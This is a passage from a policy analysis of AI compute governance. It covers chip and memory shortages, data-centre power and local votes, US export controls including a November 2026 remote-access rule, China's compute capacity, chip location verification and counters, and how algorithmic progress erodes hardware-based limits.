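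The same four companies already have about 90% of the memory. Outbidding every other buyer for the remaining 10% would increase their supply by only about 11%, and any further increase would require new production, whatever price they offered. Epoch AI infers these shares from company revenues and chip specifications, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but no plausible error would close the gap between 12% and 90%.

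Manufacturers can increase the supply of HBM by switching wafers from ordinary DRAM. This raises prices for people who buy phones and laptops, and some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. But the scope for switching is shrinking, because AI already accounts for most DRAM demand and ordinary DRAM has become so profitable that manufacturers have less reason to switch. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in sales of consumer devices would free only about 3% of the DRAM supply.

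AI chips also carry more memory with each generation. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Memory bandwidth measures how fast chips can move data. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0–4.5-fold a year.

AI companies' room to increase their supply of logic wafers is shrinking for a different reason. Epoch AI's 12% covers several generations of manufacturing process, from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre, and the main AI chip families are all moving to 3-nanometre in 2026. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They also count ordinary processors and networking chips for AI servers, so the difference between 12% and 60% overstates how fast AI's share has grown. If AI companies took all the remaining 3-nanometre wafers, they could increase their supply by two-thirds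 at a 60% share, but by only about 16% at 86%.

Phones are the most likely source of extra wafers. If TSMC switched a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Each of those chips would also need HBM, so making them would worsen the memory shortage.

### Whether the shortage lasted through 2026

In May, when CNAS published its report, Wei was telling investors that supply would not meet demand until 2027. In October he said that the gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders even as TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC's second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and a newly announced 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should start in the first half of 2028 (张, 2026,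 *台积电法说会*).

Memory looks even tighter. SK Hynix warned in late October that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company also said that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out until 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

Customers' behaviour is better evidence that memory is scarce than the claims of memory makers, who have an interest in saying so. Fourteen customers have signed long-term contracts, backed by deposits, that cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Some are also considering HBM stacks with eight layers instead of twelve, to spread a limited supply over more chips.

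SK Hynix remains cautious about a glut. It will build the shells of new factories early but open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand appears (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). This shortens the wait for new capacity without committing the company to the full cost.

Electricity may again be the tightest constraint. In October, Bryant (2026) reported in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* that, according to Morgan Stanley's analysts, manufacturers were building more chips than there were places to put them. They expected American data-centre developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than the chips sold in that period would need. Half of the large data-centre projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground.

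However, forecasts disagree about power. SK Hynix said the power secured by cloud companies was growing by more than 100% a year, which would be fast enough to keep up with chip production. But SK Hynix's sales depend on new data centres, and a contract for power does not guarantee that the power will arrive on time.

Wafers and memory were therefore still short in October, as CNAS had found, but its expectation that chips would remain the tightest constraint had become less certain. Chip factories were selling all they could make, while the worst of the predicted power shortage was still to come. If data centres fall far enough behind, buyers will stop ordering chips they can't plug in, and the memory shortage could end without any new factories. Investors had begun to take this possibility seriously, and delays in data-centre construction were part of the reason SK Hynix's shares had fallen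 by just over half from their mid-year peak.

Chip supply is growing quickly even during the shortage, though developers would have grown even faster with more chips. For example, the total computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Electricity, sites and local permission

No company dominates electricity supply the way ASML dominates lithography. A data-centre owner can connect to the grid, burn gas on site or buy fuel cells, and manufacturers such as Caterpillar and Bloom Energy compete to sell the equipment. Almost half of planned American data-centre capacity belongs to first-time developers. Gas turbines, skilled electricians and grid connections are all scarce, but a buyer turned away by one supplier can try another.

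Every site needs permission. A utility has to agree to connect it, and the wait can last years, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. Regulators and local authorities may also have to approve the building, its water supply or its power plant. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to serve Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, a contractual warning that events outside its control might prevent it from meeting its obligations, according to The Week's *Data centers* (2026). Google halted work on two sites in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review.

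On 3 November 2026, ten American states held 41 local votes on restricting data-centre construction, by the CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Overall, 77% of voters opposed development, and citizens had started more than half of the measures. Most of the communities were small or rural, and the measures ranged from pauses and limits to bans (Industrial Info Resources, *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities*).

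These votes can delay the industry and raise its costs, but they are a poor substitute for oversight of AI. Voters objected mainly to higher electricity bills, pollution, water use and the loss of local control. A ban satisfies those objections whether the data centre would have trained a frontier model or streamed films. It also applies only within one community, so a developer can look for land in the next county. Virginia and Texas, the two largest data-centre markets in the country, were not among the ten states.

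A state or national authority could use the same permits to require anyone seeking a very large power connection to disclose who would use the computers, and could refuse applicants who would not say. A town could ask the same question, but it could do little to check the answer, and its power to refuse is greatest before construction begins.

### Few suppliers, or only short supply

Scarcity and concentration overlap in the middle of the chain and separate at its ends.

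| Step | Short in late 2026? | Few enough suppliers to act as a control point? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | No | Yes, but large buyers now design their own chips |
| Lithography machines | Not the main limit | Yes, one company |
| Logic wafers | Yes | Yes, mainly one company |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes | Yes, three companies |
| Advanced packaging | Easing | Yes for now, but alternatives are growing |
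| Server assembly | Only for lack of parts | No |
| Powered sites | Yes, and may get worse | No |

ASML is the clearest example of a control point that does not depend on a shortage. Chiam and colleagues explain that clean-room space is the immediate limit on TSMC's wafer output. More lithography machines would not help without space to install them. But a new competitor to TSMC would have nowhere else to get the machines if ASML refused to supply it.

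Memory is a weaker control point on the supply side, because a refusal to sell works only if all three manufacturers join in. They are based in South Korea and the United States and compete closely. The investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in HBM sales in the third quarter of 2026. But HBM has few legitimate buyers, since only companies that design AI processors and similar chips need it in raw form. CNAS argues that this makes an approved customer list practical. China was a major buyer in 2024, but its purchases collapsed after new American export rules at the end of that year, which suggests that a refusal can also work quickly.

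A shortage can weaken a control point by giving customers a reason to try other suppliers, as happened when TSMC was short of packaging capacity. Amkor has packaged some Nvidia chips, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's rival packaging technology to different degrees. Customers now have the same reason to look elsewhere for wafers, and Samsung and Intel are winning some orders. Their progress will probably be slower than in packaging, because a rival needs years to build a factory and must also match TSMC's technology. For now, TSMC is asserting its bargaining power more openly, according to supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026).

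Scarcity does help a government restrict chip sales, because a supplier loses little by turning away one buyer when others are waiting. When sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China stalled over regulations in March 2026, the company moved the TSMC capacity to its Rubin chips, which American customers had already ordered. In a glut, Nvidia would have had no other sales to replace the lost ones, and more reason to fight the rules.

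The companies with the most power to limit supply tend to know the least about how the chips are used. SK Hynix knows how much memory Nvidia buys, and TSMC knows how many dies it makes for Nvidia, but neither needs to know which developer will train a model with the chips. Controls on lithography, wafers and memory are therefore a good way to limit how many advanced chips exist and which designers can have them made. To limit what a particular developer does, a government has to track the chips after they are sold.

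## Export controls and monitoring of chips

Once chips leave the factory, a government may try to keep them out of a particular country, find out who owns or rents them, or find out what their users are computing. American export controls began by trying to keep chips out of particular countries and have recently moved towards identifying who owns or rents them. Governments still cannot find out what users are computing when the owner of the chips does not cooperate.

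### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A chip above certain limits needs a licence for some destinations, buyers or uses.

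The company that ships the chip applies for the licence, and anyone who later sends it on to another country may need one too. This holds even for a chip that has never been in the United States, because the foreign direct product rule extends American law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The rule lets BIS regulate the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan.

BIS reviews most applications for advanced chips in one of two ways. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. Under "case-by-case review", it weighs each sale on its merits. It also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence for goods other buyers can get without one. These barriers are only legal, and a chip works just as well for a forbidden buyer, so BIS relies on sellers to check their customers and on investigators to catch sellers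 who don't.

### From the first controls to the H200

According to BIS, the controls of 7 October 2022 restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced chips, and new rules in October 2023 reinforced them. From November 2023, companies headquartered in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo also needed a licence for chips they received elsewhere (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In December 2024, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List and placed controls on high-bandwidth memory (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024).

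The Biden administration's last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for chips almost worldwide and for some model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure whether the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies abroad still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that this raised the question of whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS did not clarify the law until 31 May 2026, when it said that the requirement had applied all along, but its guidance allowed legitimate data-centre operators to keep using the chips they had.

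Meanwhile, in January 2026, BIS loosened its controls on direct sales to China by moving chips with a TPP below 21,000 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The change covered Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that exporters had to confirm that no banned organisation would gain access to the chips, even remotely, and that Chinese buyers had to vet their own customers.

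A Chinese company could also rent chips it could not buy, as long as they stayed in another country. BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. Megaspeed says it complies with all export laws.

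### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. Owners and operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

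Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which equals about 760 H100s. That many chips would take twelve years to complete the 10²⁶ FLOP training run described earlier, but they could run about twenty copies of a large model if each copy needs a few dozen chips. The rule therefore covers Chinese companies that rent far fewer chips than frontier training requires and use them to run finished models. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among its linked sites.

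A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

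BIS will review data-centre applications case by case, so the government can decide on each large rental without the rule banning any of them. The rule's effect will depend on how BIS uses that power, and there are reasons to doubt its commitment. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department, which BIS is part of, had resisted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but Commerce had not, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). President Trump said the disagreement was between officials who want to be friendly with China and others who want a confrontation, and called both views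 acceptable.

Nvidia then voluntarily stopped selling AI chips to China. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the third quarter but was no longer shipping them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

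### How much compute China has

The effect of the controls is easiest to see at a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, based on satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment. The site's capacity is about 0.5% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably working worldwide at the end of 2025, and 7% of what Anthropic was using then.

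Horinger's computers can draw 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a cluster of actual H100s needs about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 the site's power capacity will double but its computing power will grow by only about three-quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Even so, Horinger is big enough for large training runs. If Huawei used the whole site for one run at 35% utilisation, it could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks. At 15%, which may be more realistic for a less mature system, the run would take about fourteen weeks. The controls have left China with far less compute than American developers have, but have not prevented it from training large models.

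Huawei's chip production is also small. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying these figures means Nvidia produces around 200 times as much computing power as Huawei. By 2028, the memory gap should fall to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, while Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine times. Nvidia would then still produce about 100 times as much computing power.

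These figures understate China's share of the world's compute, because Chinese companies also use foreign chips. At an assumed price of $25,000–30,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in the third quarter would equal 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. Licensed sales in that quarter may therefore have added as much computing power as Huawei has at Horinger. Counts of hardware in China exclude the chips that Chinese companies rented in Southeast Asia, which are also worth billions of dollars.

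The scale of smuggling is harder to establish. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes it as reportedly widespread and growing, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield as saying that most assessments find diversion to be "relatively small and insignificant". Both could be right, since many smugglers could still handle only a small fraction of Nvidia's output. That fraction would be a large addition to Huawei's output, but it would not close the gap between the two companies. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China supplied, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

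### Whether chips are still a chokepoint

CNAS argues that the chip shortage gives the United States more leverage and more reason to use it, because each H200 sold to China takes factory capacity from a newer chip that an American or allied company could have had. The January rule tried to address this by requiring exporters to certify that their sales to China would not take capacity from the American market, but CNAS doubts that any company could credibly promise this.

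This argument depends on chips being in short supply. If American data centres lack the electricity to run more chips, as Morgan Stanley's analysts expected in October, an H200 sold to China might otherwise sit unused. Even without a shortage, CNAS could object that the sale adds to China's computing power.

Chatham House questions whether control over chips still gives control over AI. It argues that high demand makes export controls hard to enforce, that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, and that countries also benefit from spreading smaller models through their economies, which takes fewer advanced chips. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a high-performing model at much lower cost than its American competitors. It proposes that governments instead combine limits on training compute with checks on who uses frontier models through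 the cloud and what queries they run.

The two organisations disagree less than the titles of their papers imply. Chatham House accepts that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and CNAS does not claim that they can stop China from building advanced AI. CNAS wants to keep a lead, and limiting Chinese developers' compute is enough for that. Chatham House asks whether hardware controls alone can prevent China from developing advanced AI, and Horinger is good evidence that they can't. DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against CNAS's position, because DeepSeek might have done still better with more chips.

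Export controls may also help China develop substitutes sooner, as Curl and Rozenshtein warned, because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia give Huawei revenue and experience. Supporters of limited sales argue that American chips keep China dependent. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by encouraging the rival country to innovate, while very loose ones let buyers evade them.

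CNAS replies that Beijing is already spending billions on its own chips whatever the United States sells, and that chip sales do not create lasting dependence. Recent evidence gives this reply some support. Nvidia's third-quarter sales suggest that many Chinese companies still preferred American chips when they could get them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this partly to the unstable, poorly documented software that developers need to use Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded open models in May 2026 and recorded only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, as disclosing that it used Huawei's chips. However, many developers do not disclose their hardware, and Chinese companies may have reasons to be discreet. The delivery company Meituan says it trained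 a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim that Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

Huawei is also improving more slowly than Nvidia. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the companies' plans implied a gap of seventeen times by 2027. If controls are speeding up Chinese chip design, the effect has so far been too small to offset the loss of access to the best factories. Memory may be different, because China's output is growing quickly from a low base. It is impossible to observe how fast that output would have grown without the December 2024 ban, so the substitution argument remains plausible over a decade, although there is little support for it in the figures up to 2028.

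### Customer checks by cloud providers

Export controls on rented chips work only if someone knows who is renting them. Ansari describes a system, similar to banks' checks against money laundering, in which a cloud provider verifies a customer's identity, owners, key staff, and stated purpose. The provider could also add up the customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total nears a legal limit, without looking at any code or data.

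The United States tried something similar with an executive order in October 2023, which required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari regards it as proof that such reporting is practical but notes that nobody tested whether the reports were accurate when customers tried to mislead their provider.

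The November rule revives these checks by requiring data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Because this duty is attached to the chips, it also applies to a Malaysian operator that no American cloud regulation would cover. BIS's main threat against such an operator is to cut off future supplies, which is powerful while chips are scarce and the operator wants to grow. The threat is weaker if the operator has all the chips it needs or can buy from Huawei.

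Each cloud provider also sees only its own customers. A company that rents from several unconnected providers could stay below the threshold at each, and the providers would have to share information to discover the total. The system does not cover companies that own their chips.

Providers can learn a little about what a customer is doing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, across ten kinds of model, from signs such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. But the researchers tested it on users who had no reason to hide anything, and it could not tell a medical model from a military one. The November rule already depends on such distinctions, because it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. A data centre that claims the exemption has to know what its Chinese customers are running, and BIS has to be able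 to check.

### How a chip could prove where it is

Location verification would help with the narrower problem that exporters often can't tell where a chip went after they sold it. The Chip Security Act, which a US House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require location verification for exported AI chips, along with reports of suspected diversion.

The method that Ansari considers closest to use relies on the speed of light. It works as follows:

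1. A server at a known location sends a random number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The signature proves which chip replied.
3. The server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip cannot be further away than light could have gone in half that time.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. Light covers 1,500 kilometres in 5 milliseconds, half the round trip, so the chip must be within that distance. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and the mainland is further, so the chip is in neither. Signals in real networks travel more slowly than light in a vacuum and take indirect routes, so the true distance is probably much shorter. Delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is.

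The check shows only the general area where a chip is located. A chip within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore could be in any of several countries, though servers in other places would narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the replies, so companies could start with software alone. Protecting the signing key from a determined owner with laboratory equipment would need new hardware, which Ansari says still requires research.

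A chip that does not reply may have broken, or its owner may have switched it off. Investigators could treat the missing reply as a reason to inspect the data centre, which is far cheaper than inspecting every site. Some proposals would disable a chip that could not confirm its location. Other countries would probably resist this, since it would let the United States switch off computers on their territory.

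Location verification also would not have detected the rentals that led to the November rule, because a chip in Malaysia rented to a company in Beijing is still where its exporter said it would be.

### Measuring what a chip computes

Ansari assesses 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI and grades them as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The grades are based on published work, not new tests. Methods that rely on existing records, inspections or legal powers rate as closer to use, while those that would reveal more about an uncooperative owner's computing tend to be further away. The methods that an international treaty would need most, including tamper-resistant counters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are among the least mature.

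| Control | Keeps chips from a country | Shows who has them | Shows what they compute | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Yes, apart from smuggling | At the time of sale | No | Currently deployable |
| Cloud customer checks | Can block rentals | Yes, for rented chips | Roughly | Near-term |
| Location verification by software | Helps detect diversion | Shows where, not who | No | Near-term |
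| Counters on the chip | Only with an off-switch | No | Amount, but not purpose | Requires research |

The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and someone who controlled the chip's internal software could interfere with them. Ansari considers them suitable only where the owner cooperates. One proposal would add thousands of small security circuits, each of which would disable part of the chip when its permitted number of operations ran out. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would use 0.5% of an H100's transistors, though Ansari suspects that proper protection against attack would need more. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but it may slow the chip down, and a single successful attack would defeat it.

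A design can be useful without withstanding every attack. Signed software would stop most companies that wanted to avoid paying a fee or filing a report. A state with a specialised laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be impractical. Such a state would pose a greater danger if it could insert a hidden flaw during design or manufacture. Ansari therefore recommends the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering may be possible but must leave evidence.

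The main obstacle may be time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common. If work began at the end of 2026, the counters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips sold in the meantime would not have them. Governments can require the counters only while a few companies in cooperative countries make nearly all advanced chips.

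## How algorithmic progress weakens control through hardware

If counters on chips become widespread only in the early 2030s, they may come too late for the training runs that worry people today, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as a yearly factor. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, a model that takes 90,000 chips to train now would take 30,000 next year and 10,000 the year after. The name is slightly misleading, because much of the reduction may come from better training data, as Ho (2026) explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

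### How researchers measure it, and why they disagree

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of ability, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and see how fast that minimum falls. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) compares two Chinese Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The second outperformed the first with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute requirement would fall 40-fold in a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI systems, relating ability to compute and release date. Ho admits that one such statistical model, in a paper Ho co-wrote, wrongly assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time.

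The main published estimates of algorithmic progress run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered only pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Its 95% interval is 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The high figure is Scher's, based on models released between 2023 and 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold. Ho's own best guess is now 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

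Part of the gap arises because the studies measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an ability falls after a first model has shown it. Catch-up can be fast because followers know the ability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. Progress at the frontier is how much further the leader would get with the same compute, which nobody can observe directly. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for the spread of dangerous abilities.

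Noise accounts for much of the rest. Scher's trend lines for different levels of ability fell by between 2-fold and 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 57-fold, which the title rounds up. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less, but no discovery made in that week explains the difference. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another disputed model, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is more reliable. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold. This is closer to a critic's view than their argument suggested, since the critic had called the method unreliable but still forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year on the same index.

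Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which developers are included. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Some of that difference may reflect real skill, but developers can also train a small model to do well on a known exam without making it equally good at other tasks.

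Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question whether one yearly rate of algorithmic progress can apply to everyone. Earlier work attributed a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to better algorithms, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with old and new methods, added estimates from other papers, and could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, or at most 1.5-fold a year. Most of the missing gain appears to come from the transformer, the network design behind current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the training run. In their experiments, that advantage was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP.

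If this is right, rates of progress measured on large models overstate what a developer with little compute has gained. But the paper extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸. The experiments also leave out most improvements in data and post-training, where much of the industry's recent effort has gone.

### What the range means for one training run

Suppose an ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The table shows what it would need after three years, again assuming H100 chips at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

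| Yearly progress | FLOP needed | Cost of the run | H100s needed to finish in 33 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | $160 million | 100,000 |
| 3-fold | 4×10²⁴ | $6 million | 3,700 |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | $160,000 | 100 |
| 60-fold | 5×10²⁰ | $740 | 1, in about 15 days |

Cheaper chips would lower these costs further. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Three more years at that rate would divide each cost by 3.3, so the run in the third row would cost about $48,000.

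The last row is a calculation and should not be read as a forecast. Several of Scher's steepest trend lines cover less than a year, and if that rate held for three years, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would need a run hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3's in 2020. The third row is harder to dismiss because it uses Ho's best guess. A hundred H100s is well below the roughly 760 at which the American export rule of November 2026 begins to apply to rented chips. These figures cover only the final training run, and a developer would still need people who knew how to carry it out.

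### Who gains from cheaper training

Cheaper training does not by itself close the gap between small developers and large ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects, following *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020). The access effect is that a given ability costs less, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more ability, so developers with the largest budgets gain too.

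If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, a university that can afford 10²³ FLOP could in three years reproduce an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. A leading company that kept using 10²⁶ FLOP would by then have the equivalent of 10²⁹ today, so it would still be a thousand times ahead. Its lead would grow by another factor of 125 if it also increased its training compute 5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds frontier training compute has grown since 2020.

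New abilities, including dangerous ones, should usually appear first at the companies with the most compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models in their data to training compute, which supports this. Some specialised models are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, so a dangerous biological tool could come from a developer that nobody was watching.

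The lead protects the public when the leader notices a danger early and can use a better model to defend against it. For example, a company whose model finds software flaws can help fix them before weaker models find the same ones. This requires good testing, and someone has to install the fixes in time. A lead may help little in biology, because even a much better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design. A lead also doesn't protect against models that nobody can control, because if the leader declines to build one, cheaper training eventually lets someone less careful do so.

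Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether the lead lasts. They compare a developer on a fixed budget with one whose budget grows exponentially, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. In standard scaling laws, a language model's avoidable prediction error is A × C^−α, where C is training compute adjusted for algorithmic progress, and A and α are positive constants. The difference between the two developers is:

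gap = A × (small developer's C)^−α − A × (leader's C)^−α

Both terms shrink towards zero as compute grows, so the gap eventually closes, though it may widen for years first. The same is true of any score with a maximum. If a measure has no maximum, then under mild conditions the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

Whether the leader stays ahead therefore depends on the measure. An agent's success rate on one-hour programming tasks cannot exceed 100%, and cheap models will eventually get close to that. The length of task it can complete half the time has no such limit, so the leader can stay ahead on that measure indefinitely. Some dangers also have a ceiling. Once a model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further ability adds little to the harm, and it matters little that a better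 model exists elsewhere. Other dangers, such as the number of networks an attacker can break into, have no obvious ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limits on compute can only delay dangers of the first kind.

### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments might use that time, and what would prevent them from restraining AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. The regime Barnett wants to keep possible comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty Barnett wrote with three colleagues there.

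Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would track new chips and restrict research that made AI more capable or weakened the monitoring. People could keep using existing models. The ban would rule out training runs as large as some already completed, such as DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP.

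The restrictions on research exist because a limit on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Without them, the compute needed for an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below the 10²⁴ limit in just over four years if algorithmic efficiency improved 3-fold a year, in two years at 10-fold, and in less than fourteen months at 60-fold. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to watch many more, smaller clusters.

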